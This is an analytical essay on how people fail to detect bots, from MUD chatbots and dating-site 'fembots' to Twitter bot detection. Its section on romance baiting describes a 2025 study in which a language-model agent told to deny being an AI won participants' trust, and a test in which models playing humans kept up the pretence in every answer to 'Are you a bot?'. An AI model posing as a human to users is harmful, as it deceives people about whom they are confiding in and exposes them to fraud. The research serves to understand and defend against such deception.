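Barry first asked Julia how she had answered so fast on 14 July, and she replied, "So?" On 19 July he asked twice more, the second time in capitals and with a demand to know who Julia was. He got a remark about a map that didn't work. Speed was a good thing to ask about because fast replies were a diagnostic cue, the term later sections use for a feature that differs between machines and people.

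On 20 July Barry asked, "Are you synthetic", and Julia replied that it couldn't understand him, probably because the word "synthetic" is not in the code that Foner prints. Later that day he asked whether Julia was real or Memorex, a brand of recording tape whose advertisements claimed that nobody could tell its recordings from live sound. Julia replied, "I'm as real as you are, barry." He asked about the speed yet again, and the program gave the unrelated answer that it had PMS. Barry accepted this as a reason to leave Julia alone for a while.

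The next day Julia used a stock line to ask Barry whether it had convinced him yet that it was a computer. He guessed that Julia was real. By the end of that conversation, after a string of unconnected remarks about children, Boston and hockey, he had changed his mind. He wrote, "I give up you are fake aren't you", and Julia answered, "That's what I can't tell you."

On 22 July Barry finally told a room of other players that Julia said the same things every time, and asked how anyone could type so fast. A player called KeyLime told him twice that it was macros, stored commands or phrases that a user can trigger with a few keystrokes. The man in Iowa had invented almost the same explanation for MGonz, and it left open whether a person was pressing the keys. Barry replied that he needed to do some programming. Mauldin was not sure that Barry ever understood what Julia was.

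### Lara and the boring hockey fan

Foner also interviewed someone who did not yet know that Julia was a bot. Lara, who planned to become a primary school teacher, had met Julia a few days earlier on a MUD called DruidMUCK. Foner took Lara to a quiet street in the game so that no passing player would tell her, and asked for her impressions of Julia.

Julia wanted to talk to Lara only about hockey, yet didn't know what the Stanley Cup was, and had asked her twice, days apart, whether she was a hockey fan. "Maybe she was just kidding around with me," Lara suggested. Lara had also noticed that Julia was almost always online and seldom idle. She later recalled in an email that she had wondered whether Julia had a condition such as Down's syndrome. Lara had tried to be patient, then began to avoid Julia.

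After the interview Lara talked to Julia again for 30 or 40 minutes. Within five or ten minutes she realised from the repeated questions that Julia was a robot. She then tried slang and unfamiliar subjects, which it could not handle, and checked her conclusion with someone who knew Julia.

Foner attributes Lara's discovery to her own observation and her knowledge that such programs were possible. She had supplied some dialogue for one that a friend was writing. But the interview must have helped. Foner had not told her what Julia was, but had asked a series of questions about it and agreed that it was "kinda peculiar in various ways". In Levine's terms, that comes close to a warning from a third party. Julia had repeated itself from the start, and Lara had already remarked on it, but she looked for an explanation only after someone else had taken an interest.

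Her earlier guesses resemble those of the psychiatrists who put PARRY's irrelevant answers down to a patient's defensiveness. The man in Iowa and Barry went further by raising the possibility of a machine themselves. To recognize the program, they also had to find a machine more likely than a slow typist with stored phrases or a woman who wouldn't give a straight answer, and in 1989 or 1992 most people had far more experience of irritating strangers than of talking programs. Asking directly didn't settle the matter, since Mauldin had prepared answers for that question.

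### The "bot spot" and the players who gave warnings

Experienced players could spot bots without talking to them. A MUD could list everyone online by how long they had been connected. When the server crashed and restarted, everyone had to reconnect. Bots retried automatically every few seconds, so they usually got back first and appeared at the far end of the list, which players called the "bot spot".

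On one list of DruidMUCK players, Julia had been online for 3 days and 19 hours and idle for 7 seconds. The two players with the next longest connections had been idle for three hours and a day, as expected of people who had left their computers running. Julia's combination of a very long connection and constant activity looked inhuman. Lara had noticed both but did not know what they meant.

The sign could also mislead. On another MUD, Space Madness, the player in the bot spot was Phi, a human friend of Foner's who had been online for more than three days and idle for 9 seconds. After a crash, his software tried to reconnect him every 144 seconds, and this time it had connected before Xeglon, a bot of Julia's family, which was next to him on the list. Anyone judging by position alone would have mistaken Phi for a bot, because the list recorded how an account had connected, which a person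 could automate while still doing the talking.

Most newcomers didn't know the trick, but they could learn about Julia from others. Robyn, a player, already knew that Julia was a bot when Foner introduced them. Over the next two or three hours, about half the players Robyn met went out of their way to tell her so. Foner first suspected that male players were being gallant towards a female character, but players with female characters gave the same warning. Perhaps they wanted to spare her the wasted effort. Whether a newcomer knew that Julia was a bot therefore depended on whom they had met first.

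Robyn's visit also counts against Humphrys's claim that people don't have long conversations with a program once they know what it is. She spent hours with Julia, which she had not mistaken for a person. Her visit was very different from an hour and a half of insults from MGonz, since Julia could be useful as well as amusing and other players were around. Still, some people evidently stay interested when they know they are talking to a program.

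### AOLiza and Jenny18

Unannounced bots later moved to commercial messaging and public chat rooms. AOLiza began answering people on AOL Instant Messenger in 2000, which displeased AOL, and Jake Kaufman ran Jenny18 on Internet Relay Chat in 2001 and 2002. Jenny18 posed as an 18-year-old woman looking for sexual conversation. Kaufman, whose background was in music, told Humphrys that realistic replies mattered more than clever algorithms, and that people mostly type short remarks. He therefore gave the bot 500 ways of saying "Huh?" or "I don't understand", along with excuses for men who wanted to talk by telephone. Humphrys counts its conversations as a series of passed Turing tests. However, someone enjoying a fantasy has little reason to check who is typing, and the logs show how eagerly some men responded but not what each man believed.

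## Bots in online dating and romance fraud, 2006–2025

Members of a dating site expect messages from strangers and hope to like whoever sent them, so a bot can start a conversation there with little pretext. Bots could also make money on these sites, and in the largest documented case the money went to the company running the site.

### Robert Epstein and "Ivana"

Robert Epstein, an American psychologist, should have been unusually hard to fool because in the early 1990s he directed the Loebner Prize competition, an annual contest in which judges try to tell programs from people. He was editing a 600-page book on the same subject when he published an account of being fooled himself. *From Russia, with Love* (Epstein, 2007) describes how he wrote to a woman on a dating site whose photo he liked and whose profile placed her near him in California. The woman, whom he calls Ivana, answered affectionately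 in poor English and admitted that she lived in Russia.

After two months Epstein was "not suspicious exactly but at least concerned". There had been no phone calls, and Ivana was vague about meeting. The letters were often about her mother and her friends but never about films, music, books or politics. When Epstein commented on President Putin's latest crackdown, the reply didn't mention it. In the Radiolab episode *Talking to Machines* (2011), he recalled that he also got no answer to his questions about a planned trip to Moscow.

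In January, Ivana wrote that she had been praising Epstein to a friend during a walk in a park. He looked up the weather in her city, Nizhny Novgorod, and found that it had been 12 degrees Fahrenheit (−11 °C) and snowing heavily. He asked about this and got no answer. The walk was weak evidence of deception, since people in cold countries do go out in winter. But a conflict with known facts is one of Levine's triggers for suspicion, and it made Epstein read the later letters much more carefully. He noticed that they never answered a specific question. After nearly four months of correspondence, he sent a line of random keystrokes, signed "With love", and received another long letter about Ivana's mother.

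Epstein thought the poor English was clever because it lowered his expectations. A reader might well assume that someone struggling with a foreign language would skip a remark about Russian politics, but may wonder why a fluent writer gave an irrelevant answer. Psychiatrists had similarly been able to attribute PARRY's strange replies to paranoia. Ivana's supposed home in Russia also helped explain why she never met him.

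Epstein inferred from the letters that he had been writing to a program, but he never traced the sender. His random keystrokes showed that the next letter was not a response to his, though a person could also have sent a prepared letter. *Fraudsters Automate Russian Dating Scams* (Krebs on Security, 2016) describes dating frauds that people ran mostly by email, and a package on sale to fraudsters that contained hundreds of ready-made letters. That package appeared years after Ivana, and Epstein mentions no request for money, which would be odd for a fraud that had gone on for months. Still, his evidence is not enough to tell a chatbot from a person sending prepared letters, just as the man in Iowa could not tell MGonz from a person with stored phrases.

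Epstein told Radiolab about a second case. Not long after Ivana, he was corresponding with someone else who appeared to be a woman when the bot's maker, a programmer in Britain, wrote to tell him that he had been talking to a chatbot. Because the maker told him, this case is better evidence of a program than the first, but it is less useful for learning how to spot one.

### CyberLover and its advertising

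In 2007 a Russian website advertised CyberLover, a program for flirting in chat rooms. Most of what the press reported about it came from the website and PC Tools, an Australian anti-virus company, both of which had products to sell. According to a Reuters report in the NZ Herald, the website claimed that the program could chat up as many as ten women at once and get their phone numbers, and that "not a single girl" had yet realised what she was talking to. PC Tools warned that identity thieves could use the program and called its conversation "highly intelligent". An employee of the website denied any fraud and said the program received only the information people chose to give it.

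The claims changed a little as they spread. InformationWeek's *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'*, which carried PC Tools' announcement, said the program's creators claimed it could form up to ten new relationships in 30 minutes. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General then repeated the claims in a consumer warning, citing the Reuters story. None of these accounts includes a conversation with a victim or a test of the program, which was not yet on general sale. The seller also had no obvious way of knowing that no woman had noticed, since a woman who did could have stopped replying.

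### Ashley Madison's paying customers

Ashley Madison is a dating site for people who want affairs. Men could join and receive messages for free, but had to buy credits to reply. In July 2015 hackers calling themselves the Impact Team broke into the company's network, and in August they published its data, including records of about 5.5 million female profiles.

Annalee Newitz, a journalist at the technology site Gizmodo, first tried to find out how many of those women were real. Three date columns in the database seemed, from their names, to record when a member had last read messages, replied or chatted. More than 20 million men had a date for checking their messages, compared with about 1,500 women. Partly on this basis, Newitz estimated that about 12,000 of the female profiles belonged to real, active users. The company replied that Newitz had misunderstood the columns and that women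 had sent more than 2.8 million messages in the previous week (Reisinger, 2015, *Ashley Madison and women*).

The company was right about the columns. In Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*, Newitz explained that two readers had gone through the site's source code, which the hackers had also published. The code wrote a date in those columns whenever a bot contacted a member. The 20 million men, out of 31 million, had therefore received mail from bots, and bots had started chats with about 11 million. Few women had a date in the columns because bots rarely contacted women. The leaked database did not record what human members did, so nobody could use it to count the real women. The company's figure of 2.8 million messages is not much better evidence, because it may include messages from bots that were still running in some countries.

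Another column marked the 70,572 accounts that bots used, all but 43 of them female. Staff and contractors wrote the profiles, and software then sent messages from them. The opening lines in the code were mostly variations on "hi", with a few others such as "anybody home? lol".

A recipient can't tell from a line like that whether a bot sent it, because a real woman might also type "hi". A man who wanted to test the sender with a question had to pay first. The bot had to seem human for one message, whereas Ivana's letters had to do so for months. There were some signs across many accounts, but the company worked to hide them. The code staggered the bots' starting times so that they would not all appear together. In an email quoted in Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, an employee forbade colleagues to reuse photos in different states, because members who travelled might notice.

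Christopher Russell, a bar owner in Maryland, paid $100 for credits after several women seemed interested in him, but they stopped answering once he wrote back. "I just figured they're not interested anymore," he told Kushner (2016), in *Scammers and Spammers*. He gave up after a few months and learned about the bots only from the leak. Salon's *Ashley Madison's fembot fantasy* (2015) describes a user in California who became suspicious without the leak, because he was getting messages from women who had never viewed his profile. He complained to the attorney general. Like the "bot spot" on MUDs, this clue came from the site's records of what accounts had done, not from what they said.

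Customers who realized they were talking to bots had reasons to keep quiet. According to a CNN Money report cited by Fortune (2016), the company told people who disputed charges that it would mail records of their activity to their homes. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many men noticed.

The amount of money the bots brought in is also less certain than it sounds. Fortune reports, from internal documents that Newitz found, that 80% of first purchases came from men trying to communicate with a bot. Kushner gives what looks like the same figure as the share of paying customers whom a bot had contacted. Kushner's version is much weaker evidence that the bots caused the purchases, because about 65% of all the men in the leaked database had received bot mail.

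### What the Federal Trade Commission alleged

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the site's owner in December 2016. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) reported 28,417 "engager profiles" on the site in 2014, all but three of them female. This is lower than Gizmodo's count, which covered every marked account in the leaked database. The FTC alleged that staff had built the profiles from the photos and details of members who had been inactive for a year or more, and that the profiles sent automated replies and stock messages to members without credits. It also alleged that consumers had "no way" to tell these profiles from real members, and that many paid for full membership to write to them.

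The company settled at once. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) states that it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order forbids the company to mislead US users about whether it uses fake profiles or how many real women are on the site, but does not ban fake profiles themselves. According to Fortune's *Ashley Madison Site Owner Paid $1.66 Million to Settle FTC Case* (2016), the full settlement with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia was $17.5 million, but the authorities suspended most of it because the company could not pay. The settlement also covered the data breach and a paid deletion service that did not delete everything, so the amount was not a penalty for the bots alone.

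For years the site's terms of service had mentioned profiles that attempted to "simulate communications with real members", Kushner found. In a narrow sense, then, the company had disclosed its bots. But a man who had not read the terms was as unwarned as Epstein, and the FTC's complaint treated the messages as deceptive all the same. (Later laws on disclosure are more specific about where a notice must appear.)

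### Language models in romance baiting

In romance baiting, a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Criminal groups run much of this fraud from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the people typing are trafficking victims. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could take over the conversations.

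Between 2022 and 2025, researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-fraud operations and five people whom such operations had defrauded. Of the workers, 115 had done low-level jobs, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff made first contact with targets or built up their trust, which is mostly scripted typing. The 87% figure comes from that division alone, although the study's abstract gives it as the share of scam labour in general.

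From late 2024, the interviewers asked specifically about AI. All 34 insiders they spoke to then described daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies. None described a model that built a relationship on its own, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper. Because a worker still chose what to send, most of this use did not involve an undisclosed bot.

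The experiment tested the step the insiders had not reported. Thirty-two volunteers enrolled, mainly from a university community, and 22 finished. They believed the study was about how people form relationships online, and that both their partners were human. They exchanged WhatsApp messages with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent built on two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both since superseded. The researchers gave the agent a life story and a record of earlier chats, made it text casually and with irregular delays, and told it to deny being an AI. All conversations were platonic.

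At the end of the week, before learning that one partner was an AI, participants filled in questionnaires about each partner. They trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if they trusted both partners equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. For how reliable the partner seemed, the difference was smaller and could more easily be chance. Participants also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

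On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Roughly ten participants (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. This result is less reliable than the one for trust. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some people may have preferred the productivity app. With so few participants, the difference would be significant at the 5% level in a standard exact test only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human partners were chatting as part of their jobs and were not experienced fraudsters, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI would outperform a professional fraudster.

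Some participants briefly suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much. One wondered about its "nice and caring" answers and asked whether it was using AI to reply. It said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, it apologized for being forgetful, and participants accepted this. Gressel and colleagues don't report exactly how many people had doubts, but nearly all who did decided the partner was human.

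Then the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias, saying that participants reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. Hindsight may well have made the answer feel obvious, but it can't explain the accuracy, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The two partners must have differed in ways that participants could remember. But participants had been able to compare an AI with a human for a week and now knew that exactly one was a machine, advantages that someone with a single new contact on a dating site doesn't have.

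Asking the AI directly would not have helped. In a separate test, the researchers told three companies' models to play a human, then asked each of them five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. All 300 answers kept up the pretence. Three automatic filters failed to correctly identify any of 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, because the messages looked friendly and harmless. One of the filters caught nearly all of a set of tax frauds, which contain threats and demands.

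### Which of Ivana's signs have gone

Most of the signs that eventually alerted Epstein were absent from the conversations in 2025.

| Sign | Ivana's letters | The AI partner in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of topics | Mostly her mother and friends | So broad that it made some people suspicious |
| Response to specific remarks | Ignored them | Attentive; one participant called it "a very good listener" |
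| English | Poor, which excused irrelevant answers | Fluent and informal |
| Mistakes about earlier messages | Repeated itself without comment | Apologised for being forgetful |

Two of the signs have nearly reversed. Epstein might have caught Ivana sooner by noticing how little she knew or cared about what he wrote. The participants in 2025 became suspicious when a partner knew a lot and seemed to care a great deal. People look for the same qualities in a friend, so treating them as signs of a bot means distrusting people who are good company. No participant reported sending the AI random keystrokes, but a language model would probably respond by asking what had happened.

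The absence of phone calls is harder to compare because the experiment banned calls with both partners. In real frauds, a call no longer offers much reassurance. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that brief video calls with a digitally swapped face were routine. Epstein's check on the weather would still be possible, since an invented life can conflict with public facts, but he made it only after months of letters.

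### Whether the victims wanted to believe

Epstein thought he had been fooled partly because he "had wanted to believe" that a beautiful young woman cared about him. This is a natural explanation for romance fraud. If it is right, people with no romantic hopes should be harder to fool.

The 2025 experiment counts against it, though not decisively. Its conversations were platonic, and participants still took the AI for a person. But the researchers had told them that both partners were people, which gave them good reason to believe it whether or not they wanted to. Some also became attached during the week. One called the AI "my new friend" after the reveal, and may not have wanted to doubt it earlier.

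Earlier cases are clearer on this point. DOCTOR only irritated the vice president at BBN, and Lara found Julia boring, yet both thought they were talking to a person. Rollo Carpenter, who made the web chatbot Cleverbot, told Radiolab that several people a day emailed him convinced that it was connecting them to a human, even though the site said it was a bot. We can't tell how common this mistake was without knowing how many people used Cleverbot, but romance is unlikely to explain every case.

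Russell's case is a problem for the theory even though he was looking for a date. If he had believed whatever pleased him, he probably wouldn't have concluded that one woman after another had lost interest in him, because it would have hurt less to think they were bots. He assumed the women were real because people on dating sites often stop replying. That reasoning is closer to Street's informed guess than to wishful thinking.

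Desire may matter more for how long people stay. Epstein was uneasy after two months but kept writing for nearly two more, and his hopes probably made him slower to test Ivana. They also kept him in the correspondence, which gave him more and more evidence. Lara, who had no such reason to continue, began avoiding Julia.

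## Automated accounts on social media, 2008–2022

On social media, a bot could join people's circles of contacts almost without writing a word, whereas a bot on a dating site had to write something the recipient wanted to answer. Two Facebook users became "friends" when one sent a request and the other accepted it. On Twitter (now X), anyone could follow another account's short public posts without asking, and could "retweet" them to their own followers. Social bots exploited these one-click decisions, and several groups of researchers released their own bots to find out how often people would accept, follow or retweet them.

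### A profile and a timetable

*Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) describes 120 simple Twitter bots. Each had a name, a photo, a biography and a few starting followers, some of which were other bots in the experiment. Each bot posted ten tweets before approaching anyone. Software then activated it at random intervals of up to one or two hours, and each time it tweeted or retweeted, then followed between one and five people from a list of targets. All the bots stopped between 10 p.m. and 9 a.m. Pacific time, as if they were asleep.

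None of the bots could answer a question. Half of them copied their tweets from strangers, choosing ones with words their targets often used. The others copied about half the time and otherwise generated tweets from their targets' recent ones using Mark V. Shaney's method, which picks each word according to the two before it. This produced lines such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see".

### Friend requests from strangers on Facebook

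In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011) ran 102 bots on Facebook for eight weeks. The bots posted random quotations from a website. They befriended one another first, so that no profile looked friendless, and then sent friend requests to 5,053 people picked at random, of whom 976 (19.3%) accepted. People accepted 22.3% of requests from bots with female profiles and 15.9% from bots with male profiles.

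In the second phase, the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted. The paper gives 1,921 acceptances for this phase, but its overall total of 3,055 acceptances implies 2,079, the figure The Register (2011) reported. At 2,079, the acceptance rate was about 59%, three times the rate for people picked at random. The acceptance rate also rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80%.

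A mutual friend seems to vouch for a stranger, though here the friend had only accepted the bot's request too. Each acceptance made the next one easier to get. But some of the increase may have come from people with many friends, who were more likely to accept strangers in the first phase and are also the most likely to share friends with a bot. The experiment didn't separate the two effects.

The study also didn't include friend requests from real strangers for comparison, so it can't show how many people would have refused if they had known that a program was asking. Many who accepted probably never considered who or what was behind the profile, as Levine's truth-default theory would predict for such a quick decision. Accepting exposed personal information, as the bots could see the email addresses of 2.4% of these people before the friendships began and 71.8% afterwards.

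Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 bots, all with female profiles, and apparently only because users had reported them as spam. Users can report an account as spam without suspecting that it is automated. In a pilot study without the quotations and the initial friendships, Facebook had blocked 14 of 15 bots.

### Followers and replies on Twitter

Also in 2011, the Web Ecology Project, a group that researches online culture, held a contest in which three teams released bots among 500 Twitter users. *Experiments show how good they are at creating human interaction on Net* (Staub, 2011) reports that hundreds of these users conversed with the bots over two weeks without knowing it. Tim Hwang, one of the organisers, wanted to know whether bots could reliably change "the way people are connecting and talking online". Wagner and colleagues later found that the users who responded tended to be sociable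 people who already talked to many others on Twitter. This suggests that whether someone replied often depended more on their habits than on how convincing the bot was.

The 120 bots that Freitas and colleagues built ran for 30 days. In that time, 1,952 different accounts followed them, and 1,187 accounts replied to them, mentioned them, or retweeted or "favorited" their tweets. More than a fifth of the bots gained over 100 followers each. Twitter suspended 38 of the 120, mostly the ones created last. Freitas and colleagues suspected that Twitter had by then noticed how many new accounts came from the same few internet addresses.

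The bots that generated some of their own text drew more responses than those that only copied text. Freitas and colleagues inferred that Twitter users could not tell the generated tweets from human ones, many of which are also ungrammatical. But a confusing tweet may also attract replies from people wondering what it means. The comparison also left out suspended bots, and Twitter had suspended the text-generating bots more often, so the least convincing of them may have been missing.

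Bots that followed software developers with no particular ties to each other gained the most followers, while bots that followed a closely connected group of developers gained the fewest. Mutual contacts had helped the Facebook bots, but a tight network doesn't always help. Perhaps people who know one another well notice an outsider sooner, or warn each other as MUD players did about Julia.

### Judging one account at a time

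The people in these experiments had not been warned about bots, and most had no reason to examine the accounts closely. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) instead tested people whose task was to find bots. They paid 247 online workers from 42 countries to label Twitter accounts as spambots, genuine or impossible to classify. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority decided its label.

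The older bots in the test posted almost nothing but job advertisements. The newer ones included almost 1,000 accounts that a marketing firm had run for a candidate for mayor of Rome. Their profiles used stolen photos and invented biographies, and they had thousands of followers and posted a few quotations, songs or videos a day. Dozens of people had replied to the quotations, trying to start a conversation. But whenever the candidate posted a tweet, all the accounts retweeted it within minutes. Another group of newer bots mixed advertisements for goods on Amazon with harmless tweets.

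| Accounts | Number judged | Judged to be spambots |
|---|---|---|
| Older spambots | 1,516 | 91% |
| Newer social bots | 1,393 | 24% |
| Genuine users | 1,377 | 8% |

Treating the majority verdicts as those of a single judge gives a d′ of about 2.8 for the older bots and 0.7 for the newer ones. The workers therefore did better than chance even on the newer bots, but they missed three out of four. They caught only 8% of the Rome accounts, compared with 51% of the Amazon advertisers.

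The 91% figure somewhat overstates how well people recognise old-fashioned spambots, because Cresci and colleagues kept only workers who had passed a test made up partly of such bots. Even so, the gap between the results for older and newer bots is too large for this screening to explain all of it.

The workers also had a disadvantage that more care might not have overcome. Cresci and colleagues had identified the Rome bots by comparing accounts, but a worker looking at one account could not see that hundreds of others had retweeted the same thing at the same time. A program that compared accounts did far better, correctly classifying 98% of a mixed set of Rome bots and genuine users. It wrote each account's actions as a string of letters, one for each type of action, and searched for long stretches that many accounts shared. The 98% figure calls for some caution, because the correct answers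 also came from comparing accounts, which gives an advantage to a program that does the same.

### Who is duped, and according to whom

Kenny and colleagues (2022), in *Duped by Bots*, asked 113 Americans to judge 50 real Twitter profiles from the time of the 2018 midterm elections. Participants saw each profile's photo, background image, biography, join date, follower counts and a single tweet, but could not open the full account. About half the profiles were probably bots, and the researchers warned participants in the instructions to be on their guard.

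Participants nonetheless called most of the profiles human. Their ability to tell the two apart was slight, roughly equivalent to a d′ of 0.4, and those who reported the most experience with social media did worse than the rest. Kenny and colleagues suggest that heavy users become confident without ever learning whether their guesses were right. Participants were also readier to answer "bot" when a profile's politics differed from their own. (The paper is inconsistent about whether political disagreement also made them better at telling bots from humans.)

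A follow-up, *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training* (Kenny and colleagues, 2023), found that training and help with judging the profiles both improved detection, but a warning alone did not. In *I Have No Idea What a Social Bot Is*, another test from 2022, participants misclassified more than half of the accounts they saw and were wrong about bots more often than about humans. Some confused bots with other things.

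Nobody knew for certain which of the 50 profiles in the 2022 experiment were bots. Kenny and colleagues relied on two classifiers, Botometer and Bot-hunter, and used only profiles on which the two roughly agreed. There is some evidence that the scores were informative, since about a year later Twitter had suspended 7 of the 13 highest-scoring accounts and none of the lowest-scoring ones. But a participant who disagreed with the classifiers may sometimes have been right, and by then other researchers had found that Botometer made many mistakes.

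### How Botometer scored an account

Indiana University opened Botometer, a free bot-detection service originally called BotOrNot, in May 2014. As Davis, Varol and colleagues explain in *BotOrNot* (2016), the service used more than a thousand features of a Twitter account. These included the account's age, how often and when it tweeted, how many followers its contacts had, and the grammar and emotional tone of its tweets.

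A classifier called a random forest turned these features into a score. It consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an account and ends in a vote for "bot" or "human". A computer works out the tests beforehand from thousands of accounts already labeled as one or the other. After some adjustment, the votes gave a score from 0 to 1, which the website showed on a scale from 0 to 5.

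The score therefore measured how closely an account resembled those labelled as bots, and some of those labels were doubtful. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that the largest group consisted of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, and that the people who collected them had never claimed they were automated. Other accounts carried the label because they had joined "follow trains", in which human activists follow one another to build an audience.

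Anyone counting bots also had to decide what score would classify an account as a bot. Keller and Klinger, who studied followers of German political parties, chose 0.76. The Pew Research Center had people examine some of the accounts in its own study and chose 0.43, the threshold that best matched their judgements. Pew's method is less arbitrary, but it depends on people being able to recognise bots.

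### Why counting the flagged accounts is circular

Gallwitz and Kreil's theoretical objection concerns the base rate. Suppose that an account's features are L times as common among bots as among humans, and that a share p of all accounts are bots. The probability that this account is a bot is then

pL / (pL + 1 − p)

If an account's features are four times as likely in a bot as in a human (L = 4), the probability that it is a bot is 80% when half of all accounts are bots, 41% when 15% are, and 4% when 1% are. Botometer's basic score assumed a base rate of roughly 50%, and its more cautious "complete automation probability" assumed 15%. Researchers thus had to assume a share of bots to classify the accounts, and then counted the classified accounts to find that share. The problem would disappear only if bots and humans hardly overlapped in their features.

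In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) measured how often Botometer misclassified accounts. They collected its scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months. The accounts included politicians, openly declared bots, and accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. They then simulated a population in which 15% of accounts were bots. With a threshold of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. With German politicians as the human accounts, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

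The 41% share of humans among flagged accounts corresponds to a false-alarm rate of only about 2.5%, which most people would consider low. The assumption that 15% of all accounts were bots came from research with an earlier version of Botometer. If the real figure was 5%, the same hit and false-alarm rates would make about 70% of the flagged accounts human.

The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of one group of bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others, so a study's results could depend on the day researchers ran it.

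### Doctors, party branches and a sick dog

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated Keller and Klinger's study and then checked who was behind the flagged accounts. The original study had classified 9.9% of the parties' followers as bots during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019, Botometer flagged 51.8% at the same threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 109 of the flagged accounts at regular intervals from the full list and examined their tweets, timing and posting software. They judged none to be a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to give any new account a high score. One of these belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help.

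Gallwitz and Kreil then obtained the list of flagged accounts from a study of tweets about vaccines. The 121 they could examine included a paediatrician, a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were in the study because they had retweeted the word "vaccinations" in an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. They also cite two studies whose researchers had checked Botometer's results by hand.

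| Accounts in the study | Flagged accounts checked | Found to be automated, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Users who tweeted about vaccines | 121 | 5 |
| Users who tweeted about masks | 29 | 0 |
| Users with a view on COVID vaccines | 68 | 1 |

None of the six automated accounts posed as a person to sway opinion. One, for example, listed Dutch research jobs.

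The checks are strong evidence that most of the flagged accounts were human, but Gallwitz and Kreil went further. They wrote that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties was zero, and that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is statistically compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts being bots, which would be more than 7,000. Gallwitz and Kreil also did not check the accounts that Botometer had rated human. They examined accounts individually, a method that had failed badly with the Rome bots. This is less of a problem for the vaccine sample, where many people used their real names and had jobs that Gallwitz and Kreil could look up. But the Rome bots look very much like a credible example of malicious social bots, since they posed as ordinary people to promote a politician.

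### The reply from Botometer's developers

Botometer's developers had warned users against treating everyone above an arbitrary score as a bot, so some of the criticism applied to other people's use of the tool. They also replied that some of the German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found one whose Facebook posts also went automatically to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that a new version of Botometer fixed some of the problems, but they thought it still had too little training data in languages other than English.

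More broadly, Botometer's developers argued against asking for a simple count of bots. In Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022), they described accounts that mixed human and automated behaviour in many ways. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which Botometer's developers co-wrote, blamed "hyped results" and misconceptions for much of the apparent conflict in the field. For accurate results, *Social Bots*, a practical guide from 2023, recommends that researchers label accounts from the setting they are studying and train a classifier on those.

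This is sensible advice, but giving it means accepting the critics' main point about studies that simply counted high scores. Classifiers didn't even flag the same accounts. In *Insights into elections*, a study of tweets about the 2018 US midterms, three detection systems flagged 254,492 accounts between them, and only eight appeared on all three lists.

The dispute reached the courts in 2022, when Elon Musk tried to withdraw from buying Twitter. Twitter reported that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fake or spam, which Musk disputed in his countersuit using Botometer. Kai-Cheng Yang, one of Botometer's developers, said Musk's number "doesn't mean anything" without details of how he got it, according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*. Michael Kearney, who had made another detector, said the share could be anywhere from under 1% to 20%, depending on the definition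 of a bot.

### Bot networks and offices full of people

Some of the most notorious "bot networks", including Russia's Internet Research Agency, consisted mostly of paid people. Journalists also found a network of false accounts promoting politicians from the German party AfD. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser describe these accounts as sockpuppets, which are run by people under false identities.

Such accounts are coordinated, as the Rome bots were, and coordination is easy to mistake for automation. Employees who follow the same instructions may post similar messages at similar times. Comparing accounts could expose them too, but it wouldn't show whether a program wrote the messages. "Influence operation" is therefore a safer name than "bot network" unless there is separate evidence that software was used.

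The wrong name can also mislead ordinary users. Someone who has read that large numbers of bots are arguing about an election may conclude that an opponent is a bot, and participants in *Duped by Bots* were already more inclined to judge a profile to be a bot when they disagreed with its politics.

### After language models

The results on friend requests are probably the least outdated, because people accepted the Facebook bots without a conversation. Better conversation matters afterwards, when a new contact writes back. The bots of 2011 and 2014 could then offer only quotations and scrambled tweets, whereas the AI partner in Gressel and colleagues' experiment kept people talking for a week.

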